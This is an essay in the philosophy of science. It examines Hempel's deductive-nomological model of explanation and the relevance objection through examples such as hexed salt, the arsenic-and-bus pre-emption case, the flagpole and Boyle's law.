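# Is falling under a general law enough to explain an event? The deductive-nomological model and the relevance objection

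## The deductive-nomological model and what it claims

The deductive-nomological (DN) model is a theory of scientific explanation. It holds that to explain an event is to deduce a statement describing it from general laws and statements about the particular circumstances. ("Nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.) Carl Hempel (1905–1997) proposed the theory in a 1942 paper on general laws in history, then developed it, first with Paul Oppenheim and later alone. The main texts are Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, and Hempel (1965), *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. Neither man claimed to have invented the idea, which they found in John Stuart Mill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Hempel*, Hempel's version dominated the philosophy of science while he was at Princeton, from 1955 to 1973.

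Critics of the model have long objected that a derivation can be completely correct and still include facts that had nothing to do with the event, or leave out what puzzled the person who asked. Whether this relevance objection succeeds depends on exactly what Hempel claimed.

### The schema and its four conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim began with a thermometer. Someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury column drops for a moment before it climbs. Why the drop? Set out as an argument, their answer looks roughly like this:

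- C₁: The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- C₂: Someone dips it rapidly into hot water.
- L₁: Glass conducts heat slowly.
- L₂: Glass expands when it gets hotter.
- L₃: Mercury expands when it gets hotter, and considerably more than glass does.
- E: The mercury column first drops and then rises.

C₁, C₂ and L₁ imply that the glass warms before the mercury. By L₂ the tube then expands before the mercury does, so the mercury has more room and its surface sinks. Once the heat has passed through the glass, L₃ applies: the mercury expands faster than its container and the column rises, which completes the derivation of E. A strict deduction would need further premises, such as the assumption that the water stays hot long enough. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed for this by saying that such statements explain the event if they are formulated adequately and completely. The premises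 also do not determine how far the column drops. Deriving that would require the coefficients of expansion, the volumes and the temperatures.

The general form allows for any number of conditions and laws:

```
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ     particular conditions
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ     general laws
---------------------------------------
E                 description of the event
```

The statements above the line make up the explanans, which does the explaining. E is the explanandum. Hempel and Oppenheim specified that the explanandum is a sentence, not the event itself. Many sentences can describe the same event, and deducing one of them may not establish the others.

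They then laid down four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must actually need them.
3. The explanans must have empirical content, so that experiment or observation could in principle test it.
4. The statements in the explanans must be true.

The third condition adds little, as Hempel and Oppenheim admitted, because premises that entail a statement about an observable event can be tested through that statement. The fourth could have required only that the available evidence strongly support the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation in one century and stop being one in the next, when new evidence came in. Hempel and Oppenheim thought it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct, although people once had good reason to believe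 it.

The second condition matters most for the relevance objection. A law meets it only if removing the law would make the argument invalid. Hempel illustrated the condition with something the philosopher John Dewey noticed while washing dishes. Dewey took some tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, and soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, and then went back in. The air trapped in the tumblers had warmed and expanded, and afterwards it cooled. By contrast, the argument "The bubbles first expanded and then receded; therefore the bubbles first expanded" is valid and has a true premise, but it explains nothing. Adding a gas law as a further premise would not help, because the conclusion follows without it.

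Hempel also claimed that a covering law (William Dray's term for a law under which someone brings an event in order to explain it) makes the particular facts relevant. He wrote that the warming of the air counts as an explanatory factor in the growth of the bubbles, and not as something that merely happened beforehand, only because of the gas laws. But the second condition tests only whether the argument logically needs the law. An argument can meet this condition even if the circumstance mentioned in the law had no bearing on what happened.

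### Laws and accidents

Because the model relies on laws, we need to know what counts as one. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" is not, even if it is true. We can explain why the oxygen in a certain cylinder expanded by citing the gas law and the fact that someone heated the oxygen at constant pressure. We can also deduce that Harry Smith is bald from the generalization about the board and the fact that he sits on it, but nobody would take this as the reason he is bald.

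The philosopher Nelson Goodman had pointed out that the gas law supports claims about cases that never arose, such as that the oxygen would have expanded if someone had heated it, whereas the school board generalization doesn't support the claim that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. Hempel accepted this difference but did not think that it defined a law. Claims about what would have happened are themselves hard to analyse, and defining laws as the generalizations that can explain would be circular in an account of what explanation is.

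Hempel considered other criteria for a law and found each inadequate. A law need not have a minimum number of instances. Newton's theory entails a law of free fall near a sphere with the earth's density and twice its radius, and this is a law whether or not such a sphere exists. A ban on mentioning particular objects would exclude Galileo's law of free fall, which refers to the earth. Hempel insisted that a law must not be equivalent to a finite list of statements about individuals. This rules out "Anyone exactly like Hitler in all respects, and facing exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia", which only restates that Hitler decided to invade. But it does not rule out the school board generalization, because that sentence does not specify who the members are. Hempel acknowledged that he had not found a satisfactory general criterion.

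The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* points out that agreement about cases may be enough for many purposes, since no one disputes that the gas law is a law and the generalization about the school board is not. The lack of a criterion for laws becomes serious when a critic produces a true, exceptionless generalization that still seems to explain nothing. A defender of the model will want to reply that the generalization is not a law, but without a criterion the defender has little reason to say so except the wish to save the model.

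### Laws that give only probabilities

Many scientific laws state probabilities, and for these Hempel devised a companion model, the inductive-statistical model. Suppose that John Jones recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. One premise is that recovery is very probable for people with the infection who take the drug, or p(R, S·P) ≈ 1. The other is that Jones had the infection and took the drug. These premises do not entail that Jones recovered, but they make it highly likely. If Jones carried a strain that resists penicillin, however, other true premises make it highly likely that he did not recover. Hempel therefore required the probability in the explanation to match the probability in any narrower class to which current knowledge assigns the case, a rule he named the requirement of maximal specificity. He placed no such requirement on DN explanations, because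 true premises can never entail contradictory conclusions. That is correct, but true premises can still entail a conclusion and have nothing to do with why it is true.

### Expecting an event and understanding it

Hempel held that a deduction from laws gives understanding because it shows that the event, given the laws and the circumstances, "was to be expected". Wesley Salmon later called this nomic expectability, meaning expectability on the basis of lawful connections. Hu (2021) argues that Hempel saw understanding as the aim of scientific explanation, though some commentators have read him as having no interest in it. Hempel's wording about expectation supports Hu's reading.

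Hempel turned the idea into a general requirement that any acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must contain information that gives reason to expect the event, either with certainty or with reasonable probability. This ties explanation closely to prediction. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the same argument is a prediction if someone gives it before the event and an explanation if someone gives it afterwards.

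But Hempel knew that grounds for expecting something do not always explain it. A long series of measurements may give excellent reason to expect that the next piece of metal will resist a current more when it is hot, without explaining why it does. He thought a law was missing. Koplik spots, small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles, are a harder case. If it is a law that the other symptoms always follow the spots, one can deduce from a patient's spots that he will run a fever. Yet Hempel agreed that one would not want to say that the patient ran a fever *because* he had had spots.

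Hempel responded by questioning the law. Perhaps a small local dose of the virus would produce the spots without the disease, in which case the generalization has exceptions and cannot support a DN explanation. That may be true of measles, but the reply would not work for a symptom that never occurs without its disease. Hempel left open whether every adequate prediction is also a potential explanation.

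The spots do not cause the fever, since the virus causes both. Hempel could not simply say this, because he did not want to take causation for granted. Like other early defenders of the model, he shared David Hume's suspicion of causal connections that are supposed to be more than regularities. They also thought it circular to define "explanation" through "cause" when both notions seemed equally in need of analysis. So Hempel analysed causal claims through laws. On his analysis, someone who says that a lighted cigarette caused a haystack to burn is asserting that the cigarette fell into the hay in circumstances, not fully known, in which a fire always follows. He compared a causal claim that leaves those circumstances vague to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. The note becomes more useful as someone narrows down the place.

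If this account had worked, it would have been a considerable achievement, because it would have kept causal explanation while explaining causation itself in terms of laws and logic. But if a cause is whatever precedes an effect in circumstances where the effect always follows, then a symptom that is always followed by an illness causes that illness. A defender of the model who wants to exclude irrelevant premises by requiring explanations to cite causes therefore needs a better account of causation.

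### Necessary, or sufficient?

The slogan that explaining an event means bringing it under laws conflates two claims. The first is that bringing the event under a law, at least implicitly, is necessary for explaining it. The second is that doing so is sufficient, so any argument that meets the four conditions explains its conclusion. One can hold either claim and reject the other.

Michael Scriven used an everyday accident to attack the claim that an explanation needs a law. As you reach for the dictionary, your knee catches the table and knocks over an ink bottle, and the ink ruins the carpet. Scriven held that "I knocked over the ink" is a complete explanation. He argued that a cave-man could give it and be just as sure of it, but that no one can state a true universal law covering the case without phrases like "knocked hard enough".

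Hempel replied that anyone who says "because" implicitly claims something about what generally happens in such circumstances. Without that claim, the speaker is only reporting a sequence: the table shook, then the bottle tipped, then the ink dripped. On this view, accounts like Scriven's are explanation sketches, which indicate, more or less vaguely, laws and conditions that further work could fill in. The full argument might look like this version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: whenever a knee hits a table with an inkwell on it and certain further conditions K hold, the inkwell tips over; a knee hit this table, and K held; so the inkwell tipped over. Hempel and Oppenheim had earlier said much the same about the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed.

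The reply is reasonable as an account of what the speaker is committed to, but less convincing as an account of understanding. Most people who accept the story about the ink have no idea what K contains, and it is hard to see how a law they do not know could make the accident intelligible to them. The relevance objection does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because even if there is a law behind every good explanation, some deductions from laws may not be good explanations.

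The claim in question is therefore that the conditions are sufficient. Hempel and Oppenheim were not entirely explicit about this. They called their conditions necessary, but they also wrote that the laws and antecedent conditions in the thermometer case, once complete, explain what happened. Hempel's later treatment of the measles example also suggests that he took the four conditions to be sufficient, because when a derivation did not seem explanatory, he doubted its law and left the conditions unchanged.

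A derivation can satisfy those conditions and still go wrong in at least three ways. It may rest on an irrelevant premise, as when someone notes that a witch put a spell on a spoonful of salt, adds the true generalization that all salt under a spell dissolves in water, and deduces that the salt dissolved. It may describe a process that would have produced the event if another process had not done so first, which philosophers call pre-emption. Or it may account for an aspect of the event that nobody asked about, without answering the question of why things turned out this way rather than that.

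## Derivations with irrelevant premises

The salt under a spell is Henry Kyburg's example, which he published in 1965. Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation* (1971), recalls that until he saw it he thought only statistical explanations could go wrong in this way. One of his own examples concerned John Jones, who gets over a cold within a week. The proposed explanation is that he took vitamin C, and that almost all colds clear up within a week when people take vitamin C. That is true, but almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Kyburg's example has the same fault and is deductive:

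- C₁: This is a sample of table salt, and someone has cast a dissolving spell on it.
- C₂: Someone put the sample in water.
- L: All table salt under a dissolving spell dissolves when someone puts it in water.
- E: The sample dissolved.

Salmon added another:

- C₁: John Jones is male.
- C₂: Over the past year he regularly took his wife's birth control pills.
- L: No male who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant.
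- E: John Jones did not become pregnant during the past year.

Both arguments meet the four conditions that Hempel and Oppenheim laid down. The conclusions follow from the premises. Each derivation needs its law, because nothing else in the premises connects spells with dissolving or pills with pregnancy. Observation could test the premises. And the premises are true, or easily could be. C₁ in the first argument does not imply that magic works. In the version that Salmon gives in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of the debate, casting the spell consists in wearing a funny hat, waving a wand and mumbling nonsense syllables. Table salt dissolves in water after this treatment because all table salt dissolves in water. (Strictly, there has to be enough water, but that goes for any salt.)

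Making the second condition stricter, so that the derivation had to need every premise and not only the laws, would not help. The derivation about the salt does need the premise about the spell, because the spell is one of the conditions in L, and L could not be applied to the sample without that premise. Yet the spell has no effect on whether the salt dissolves.

The examples also challenge the appeal to nomic expectability. Anyone who knew that the salt was under a spell, and knew the generalization about such salt, would have had excellent reason to expect it to dissolve. Salmon observed that we have other, better grounds for expecting this, and that the spell does not make it more probable. He concluded that it is wrong, even as a first approximation, to describe an explanation as an argument showing that the event was to be expected, and he built a theory on statistical relevance instead.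 Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity does not exclude the vitamin C case, because taking the vitamin puts Jones in a narrower class without changing the probability.

Someone might object that conditions of adequacy are normally only necessary conditions, so a bad argument can meet them all without showing that they are wrong. Salmon answered that the 1948 paper also contains a formal definition, which states sufficient as well as necessary conditions, and that his deductive examples satisfy it. He added that even a philosopher who gave up the definition would have to find a further condition, since the bad arguments form a large class and share an obvious defect.

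### How many idle conditions a law can carry

How large the class is becomes clear from a step in elementary logic. If all F are G, then all things that are both F and H are G, whatever property H may be. In symbols, with ∀x for "for every x", → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and":

```
∀x (Fx → Gx)     entails     ∀x ((Fx ∧ Hx) → Gx)
```

A law still holds when a condition is added to its antecedent, an inference logicians call strengthening the antecedent. Hempel's law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure entails that gases expand when someone heats them under constant pressure while whistling. If the chemist was whistling while heating the oxygen, a DN derivation of the expansion can include the whistling among its premises.

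Suppose a sample of salt has n properties that make no difference to whether it dissolves, such as being under a spell, having come in a blue jar, or having a left-handed owner. A law can include or omit each property, so if the properties are logically independent of one another, 2ⁿ different laws cover this sample. With ten such properties there are 1,024 laws, and 1,023 of them contain at least one irrelevant condition. If the sample lacks one of the properties, the law can include its absence instead, since table salt that did not come in a blue jar also dissolves. Any fact about the sample, even one unrelated to its chemistry, can therefore appear in a derivation that meets Hempel's conditions.

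### Whether the generalization is a law

A defender of the model can reply that "All hexed table salt dissolves in water" is not a law. This reply needs a criterion for laws, and the usual criteria count the generalization as one. Salmon illustrates them with two statements in *The First Decade (1948-57)*. Suppose that no gold sphere anywhere, ever, has a mass above 100,000 kg, and that no sphere of enriched uranium does either. Both statements are universal, and neither mentions a particular object (once we convert the kilograms into atomic units). Yet only the one about uranium is a law. Enriched uranium has a critical mass of a few kilograms, so nobody could make such a sphere, whereas nothing in physics would stop someone from joining two very large gold hemispheres. By this test, the generalization about hexed salt is also a law. It is physically impossible for hexed salt to behave differently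 from other salt, and if someone had hexed the salt that is now in the cupboard and put it in water, it would have dissolved.

The definitions in the 1948 paper are even more permissive. Hempel and Oppenheim counted as a fundamental law any true sentence that is purely universal, meaning that it applies to all things and mentions no particular one. A universal sentence that does mention a particular thing is a derivative law if it follows from fundamental laws. This second category is meant to admit statements such as Galileo's law of free fall. So if "hexed" is an acceptable predicate, the generalization about hexed salt is a fundamental law. A generalization about salt that Merlin has touched with his wand is a derivative law, because it follows from the law that all table salt dissolves.

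A ban on strange vocabulary might exclude "hexed", a word chemists have no use for, but it would not exclude the second example. Doctors use the predicate "takes birth control pills", and it belongs in good explanations of why some women do not become pregnant. The same property can be relevant in one group and irrelevant in another.

Narrowness also seems a poor reason to reject the generalization about hexed salt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biology, psychology and economics are full of generalizations that are narrow by the standards of physics and still seem to explain things. Many of them have exceptions. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each of the two versions of a gene that an organism carries has a probability of 0.5 of ending up in any one of its sperm or egg cells. Evolutionary biologists rely on this law despite its known exceptions. The generalization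 about hexed salt has no exceptions, so it is the better law in that respect.

A defender of the model could rule out derivations with irrelevant premises by requiring that a law mention only conditions relevant to the outcome. But Hempel held that facts become relevant to an event because a law connects them with it. If we must know what is relevant before we can say what counts as a law, we cannot use laws to explain relevance.

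### Using only the most general law

A defender of the deductive-nomological model might accept that the generalization is a law but forbid its use whenever a more general law is available. The explanation would then be that the sample dissolved because it was table salt, and all table salt dissolves in water.

Taken strictly, this rule excludes far too many explanations. "All table salt dissolves in water" is a special case of more general truths about ions and water molecules. Hempel and Oppenheim explained Galileo's law by deducing it from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, together with the mass and radius of the earth. If only the most general law can explain, then Galileo's law cannot explain why a stone dropped down a well takes two seconds to reach the water, and almost nothing that people outside fundamental physics offer as an explanation would count as one.

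Generality is also easy to manufacture. "Everything that is table salt or sugar dissolves in water" covers more things than the law about table salt, and we can broaden it further by adding more soluble substances to the list. Nobody would say that the salt dissolved because it was salt or sugar. (Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher later developed a subtler version of the idea, which judges explanations by how well they unify our knowledge.)

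A milder rule seems more promising. If we can delete a condition from the law and what remains is still a true law, the condition was irrelevant and the derivation does not explain. This rules out the spell and pills examples but allows derivations from Galileo's law, which becomes false without the restriction to bodies near the earth. Salmon thought that any of several technical devices could block deductive cases of this kind, and the deletion rule is an obvious candidate.

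However, the rule depends on our vocabulary. Let "hexalt" mean table salt under a dissolving spell. "All hexalt dissolves in water" is true, but it contains no separate condition about a spell to delete. One might object that "hexalt" is really a compound of two simpler ideas. Nelson Goodman answered a similar objection about his invented predicate "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue; "bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Rudolf Carnap objected that "grue" is not purely qualitative, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". According to Salmon, no account of which predicates are purely qualitative has won general acceptance. The deletion rule is still useful to people who already have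 sensible predicates, but the DN model does not tell them how to choose those predicates.

### A bad explanation, or no explanation

Perhaps these derivations are explanations, but bad ones. Their premises include the facts that the sample is table salt and that someone put it in water, both of which a chemist would mention, so the spell might be a harmless addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel gave a similar reply. He regarded relevance as purely pragmatic. He accepted that his model admits many useless explanations, but held that philosophical analysis cannot determine which explanations have practical value. The entry calls this reply cogent but adds that philosophers have not generally found it adequate.

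If we remove the spell from the first premise, the derivation fails, because L covers only hexed salt and does not entail that table salt in general dissolves. The spell is therefore not clutter that we could remove without damage, and a good explanation needs a different law. The bad explanation is also misleading. A person who believes that the salt dissolved because of the spell will expect ordinary salt to stay solid, and if Jones accepts the explanation about the pills, he has a reason to keep taking them.

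The reply also fits poorly with Hempel's other verdicts. He held that the trivial argument about Dewey's soap bubbles was not an explanation, even with a superfluous gas law added. If adding a superfluous law does not make an argument an explanation, it is hard to see why using a law with a superfluous condition would do so.

Still, the reply has some appeal as long as at least one premise is relevant, as "This is table salt" is. But the formal definition in the 1948 paper turned out to allow derivations in which the law has nothing to do with the event.

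### Explaining anything with any law

Hempel and Oppenheim wrote their definition for a simple formal language. A singular sentence in this language is about named individuals and contains no "all" or "some". A basic sentence is the simplest kind of singular sentence: it ascribes a property or relation to named individuals, or denies it, as in "Quine is a philosopher" and "Quine is not a philosopher". A theory is a true general sentence, so every law is a theory. Leaving aside some refinements, a theory T and a true singular sentence C explain a singular sentence E if:

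1. E follows from T and C together;
2. E does not follow from C alone;
3. some set of basic sentences that is compatible with T entails C but does not entail E.

The third clause is meant to exclude a kind of argument that Hempel and Oppenheim had noticed themselves. Let T be "All metals are good conductors of heat", let E be "Mount Everest is snowcapped", and let C be "If the Eiffel Tower is either not metal or a good conductor of heat, then Mount Everest is snowcapped". In standard logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its second part is true, so C is true. T entails the first part of C, so T and C together entail E. But the only way to establish C without first establishing E would be to find that the tower is metal and does not conduct heat well, which contradicts T. The third clause therefore excludes the argument.

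It does not exclude every such trick. Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved several theorems to the effect that relations of explainability hold between almost any theory and almost any singular sentence. Salmon illustrates the method with the theory that everyone is imperfect (T) and the fact that Hempel is male (E). The first step is to deduce a weaker theory from T:

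- T′: For any x and any y, either x is imperfect or, if y is a philosopher, y is male.

T′ is true because its first alternative always holds. The singular premise is:

- C: If Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male.

C is true because Hempel is male. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. By T′, either Quine is imperfect or, if Hempel is a philosopher, he is male.
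2. By C, if Quine is imperfect, Hempel is male.
3. From 1 and 2, if Hempel is a philosopher, he is male.
4. By C, if Hempel is not a philosopher, he is male.
5. Hempel either is a philosopher or is not, so by 3 and 4 he is male.

C alone does not entail this conclusion, since C would also be true if Quine were perfect and Hempel were a female philosopher. The basic sentences "Quine is not imperfect" and "Hempel is a philosopher" satisfy the third clause. Together they entail C, because they make its "if" part false, but they do not entail that Hempel is male. They are compatible with T′ but not with T, so the argument has to use T′, the weaker theory.

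So, strictly speaking, T′ rather than T "explains" why Hempel is male. This does little to help the model. As Salmon points out, by the same method we can deduce a theory from the law of the diminishing marginal utility of money and use that theory to "explain" the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### Why the repairs leave hexed salt alone

Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, traced the fault to the third clause, which asks only that some possible set of basic sentences should establish C. In the example, one member of the set is "Quine is not imperfect", which is false. Kaplan required the sentences to be true. On his revised definition, T directly explains E when:

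1. T counts as a theory in the 1948 sense;
2. C consists of one or more true basic sentences joined by "and";
3. E consists of one or more basic sentences joined by "or";
4. E follows from T and C;
5. E does not follow from C alone.

A theory also explains whatever follows from the sentences it directly explains. The derivation about Quine no longer qualifies, because its singular premise is an "if … then" sentence, not a conjunction of basic sentences.

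Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963, which adds to the 1948 definition. As Salmon describes it, Kim's requirement is that when C is rewritten as a conjunction of "or" sentences, E must not entail any of them. In the example, C becomes "Quine is not imperfect or Hempel is male" together with "Hempel is a philosopher or Hempel is male". "Hempel is male" entails both, so Kim's requirement excludes the derivation. However, Morgan's *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) showed that the definition with Kim's additions is open to a very similar trivialization, so Salmon is too generous to Kim in crediting both repairs with success. Papers citing Morgan's article, including Peter Gärdenfors's "Relevance and redundancy in deductive explanations" (1976), continued the discussion through the 1970s.

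The hexed salt derivation passes both Kaplan's test and Kim's. Let T be the generalization about hexed salt, and let C be "This is table salt, it is hexed, and it is in water", which is a conjunction of true basic sentences. "This dissolves" is a basic sentence that follows from T and C but not from C alone, so the derivation satisfies all five of Kaplan's conditions. It satisfies Kim's as well, because "This dissolves" entails none of the conjuncts of C. Kaplan's definition also guarantees that some explanations contain irrelevant laws. He wanted any sentence that a theory explains to be explainable by every stronger theory that entails the first. The law about salt combined with the law of diminishing marginal utility is stronger than the law about salt alone, so on his definition the combination explains why the salt dissolved.

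The two problems have different sources. Salmon traces the Everest and Quine cases to the rule that "p" entails "p or q" for any q, and to the related fact that a true sentence follows from anything under the "if … then" of standard logic. The repairs restrict the singular premises and conclusions that could use these features. The hexed salt derivation uses neither. Its premises are simple, and even the standard relevance logics, which logicians designed to prevent irrelevant premises from implying a conclusion, allow the step from "All table salt dissolves" to "All hexed table salt dissolves".

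It is a law that all ice melts when warmed above 0 °C at normal pressure. Deriving the melting of a particular ice cube from this law takes the same logical form as the derivation about the salt: all F that are H are G, this is F and H, so this is G. No rule about logical form can therefore accept one derivation and reject the other. Warming explains the melting because the ice would have stayed frozen without it, while the salt would have dissolved without the spell, but neither derivation includes that information.

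## When several laws cover one event

A spell has no effect on any salt, but heat does make copper longer, and so does pulling it. Hempel considered a copper rod, r, that someone heats and stretches at the same time. The rod lengthens, and two derivations are available. The first uses the heat:

- L₁: All copper rods lengthen when heated.
- C₁: r is a copper rod, and someone heated it.
- E: r lengthened.

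The second uses the pull:

- L₂: All copper rods lengthen when stretched.
- C₂: r is a copper rod, and someone stretched it.
- E: r lengthened.

Hempel got the problem from Arthur Mendel, a colleague in Princeton's music department. Each derivation can seem incomplete because it leaves out one of the two things that lengthened the rod. Hempel answered that whether it is incomplete depends on the explanandum. Either derivation conclusively explains why there was some increase in length, but neither is enough to explain how large the increase was. Suppose a metre-long rod gets 10 °C warmer, which adds about 0.17 mm, while the pull adds another 0.10 mm. To derive the total of 0.27 mm, we need the rise in temperature, the stress, and quantitative laws for their joint effect.

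Hempel called an event overdetermined if it has two or more explanations with non-equivalent premises. This covers more than cases like the rod. In a deterministic system, the laws and the state at any earlier time entail the present state, so that state may have infinitely many explanations, all using the same laws.

Hempel thereby conceded that an explanation can be complete for its explanandum and still omit something that contributed to the event. That seems reasonable, since nobody always wants every contributing factor. But his definition counts the available arguments regardless of which process produced the event. This is not a problem for the rod, because the heat and the pull each caused part of the lengthening, but it is a problem when two processes are under way and only one is completed.

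### The arsenic and the bus

Peter Achinstein devised the standard example, which Ruben discusses in *Explaining Explanation* (1990) and Bird in *Explanation and Laws* (1999). Jones eats a pound of arsenic. Soon afterwards, a bus runs him over and kills him before the poison can.

- L: Everyone who eats at least a pound of arsenic dies within 24 hours.
- C: Jones ate at least a pound of arsenic at time t.
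- E: Jones died within 24 hours of t.

If L is a law, the derivation meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the arsenic does not explain why Jones died. Unlike the spell on the salt, arsenic is relevant to events of this kind. Bird's version also includes a Mr Smith, who eats a pound of arsenic and dies of it. If we replace "Jones" with "Smith", the derivation is a good explanation.

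Ruben generalizes the example to all cases of pre-emption, since we can always derive the outcome from the pre-empted event and the appropriate law. He points out that the derivation even yields a successful prediction. Someone who saw Jones eat the arsenic could have been certain, for excellent reasons, that he would be dead the next day, so the death has the nomic expectability Hempel requires.

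Hempel had discussed a similar case of Scriven's. An aircraft accurately releases an atomic bomb above a bridge, and such bombs always destroy the bridges beneath them. While the bomb is falling, the underground movement blows up the bridge with 1,000 kilograms of dynamite. Hempel replied that deriving the bridge's destruction from the bomb relies on the false premise that the bridge was still standing when the pressure wave arrived.

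That is a good reply if the law concerns bridges that are standing when the blast reaches them. But Scriven's law concerned bombs released above a bridge, and the bridge was still standing when the aircraft released this bomb. The difficulty is plainer in the arsenic example, because Jones was alive when he ate the arsenic and the law has no further conditions.

### Whether the law needs an exception

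Perhaps the law about arsenic holds only if nothing interferes. Philosophers call this condition a *ceteris paribus* clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". If we add one to the law, the derivation needs a further premise that nothing interfered, and the bus makes that premise false.

Many laws do need a clause of this kind. A hot copper rod gets shorter if someone compresses it hard enough, so the law that heated copper expands has to exclude forces that counteract the heat. But Ruben observes that we add such clauses to protect a law from apparent counterexamples, and Jones's death is not one. If an antidote had saved him, his survival would have been an apparent counterexample. But the bus killed him within 24 hours of his eating the arsenic, so his death fits the law.

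We could add the clause anyway: "Everyone who eats a pound of arsenic, and whom nothing else kills first, dies within 24 hours." This law is true, but it follows from the original by strengthening the antecedent, the same step that gave us the law about hexed salt. The original law is also true, so the original derivation is still sound and we could delete the new clause. If we add it to deal with Jones, the deletion rule that excluded hexed salt will therefore also exclude the derivation for Smith, though he did die of arsenic.

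A different version of the law includes causation: "Eating a pound of arsenic causes death within 24 hours." Jones is a counterexample, so this law does need the clause "unless something else causes the death first", which blocks the derivation. Ruben gives two reasons why this cannot save Hempel's model. One is that Hempel analysed causal claims in terms of laws, so he could not use "causes" in the laws themselves.

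Ruben's other reason is that the new law would explain why the arsenic *caused* a death, not why the person died. If the arsenic caused the person's death, it follows that the person died, but Ruben, crediting Peter Lipton, notes that on the DN model not everything that follows from an explained statement is itself explained. For example, "Smith died" entails "Smith ate arsenic or Smith died". But this longer statement also follows from the fact that Smith ate arsenic, without any law, so the second condition excludes it.

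I think this second reason is weak, because Lipton's example works only if the law becomes unnecessary, and we still need the law to go from "the arsenic caused Smith's death" to "Smith died". But the first reason is enough. To apply the causal law to anyone, we would first have to know that nothing else had caused the death, and the model was supposed to help us find out what explains it.

### Describing the death more precisely

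Hempel's treatment of the rod suggests another reply. "Jones died within 24 hours" is a rather vague description. Suppose he died of a crushed chest, ten minutes after eating the arsenic. The law about arsenic does not entail that he died in that way at that time, so the derivation does not explain why he did. Scriven likewise argued that the bomb cannot account for when the bridge was destroyed.

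This is correct, but we can also ask why Jones died within 24 hours. If we apply Hempel's verdict about the rod, we have to say that the arsenic conclusively explains this less precise fact. That is wrong, because the arsenic played no part in killing Jones, whereas the heat caused some of the rod's lengthening.

Hempel himself gave a reason not to insist on the more precise description and refuse to explain the other one. Scriven wanted to reject any explanation that could not accommodate every known fact about the circumstances of the event. Hempel called this far too strong, since nobody expects an explanation of the bridge's destruction to account for the shape and location of the fragments or the identities of the dynamiters. Insisting on the exact minute of Jones's death would rule out the bus explanation as well as the arsenic one, because the law Bird uses for the bus is only that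 people whom a bus hits directly at 60 km/h die within 30 minutes.

More detail does not always separate the two processes, either. Suppose a hospital lamp runs on mains electricity, with a charged battery that takes over instantly if the mains fail. At noon the mains are working. From the wiring, the charge in the battery and the laws of electricity, we can deduce that the lamp is on at noon and exactly how bright it is. We can do this without knowing whether the mains are working, because the lamp would be on either way. Yet the battery is idle, and no description of the light, however precise, would show which of the two is powering it.

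### The direction of explanation

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long when the sun is 30° above the horizon. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. This explains why the shadow is that long. But we can equally derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long. Ruben lists several examples of this kind, many of which go back to Sylvain Bromberger and Scriven. For instance, if a barometer falls when and only when a storm is approaching, we can derive that a storm is approaching from the fall of the barometer.

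These derivations have the same fault as the one about Jones. A true law covers the event, but the condition in the premises does not account for it. The flagpole is not the best illustration, because it is hard to think of a case in which a shadow would explain a pole's height. Bird has a pair of examples that show the fault can't be fixed just by rewriting the law so that it works in one direction only.

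Both use Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a fixed quantity of gas multiplied by its volume is constant if the temperature does not change:

```
PV = k
```

Someone slowly pushes in the plunger of a sealed syringe until the air has lost a third of its volume. Since the volume is now 2/3 of what it was, the pressure must be 3/2 of what it was, an increase of 50%. Here the change in volume explains the change in pressure. Now suppose someone takes an air-filled balloon about five metres under water. The pressure rises by 50% and, if we ignore the tension of the rubber, the balloon loses a third of its volume. This time the change in pressure explains the change in volume.

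Deriving the pressure from the volume therefore explains only what happens to the syringe, and deriving the volume from the pressure explains only what happens to the balloon, although the law and the numbers are the same. A one-way version of Boyle's law would get one case wrong. Separate laws for syringes and balloons would not help either, because putting a weight on the plunger, instead of pushing it to a chosen mark, fixes the pressure and makes the syringe behave like the balloon.

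Hempel knew that derivations could run both ways. A simple pendulum of length l takes a time t to complete a full swing, where g is the acceleration of free fall:

```
t = 2π√(l/g)
```

A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes two seconds to complete a full swing. We can derive this time, called the period, from the length, or the length from the period. Hempel granted that people much more readily accept the first derivation as an explanation. He suggested that this is because they think we can change the length at will, while the period depends on the length. But he found this reasoning questionable, because we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. As long as the pendulum stays in the same place, neither can change without the other. He concluded that common sense provides "no clear grounds" for deciding whether such a derivation is an explanation.

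Ruben replies that Hempel's own conditions do no better, since they accept both derivations. Hempel's argument is also weak because it considers the pendulum in only one place. If we take the pendulum to the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the period becomes nearly five seconds and the length stays at 100 centimetres. So we can change the period without changing the length, but changing only the length always changes the period.

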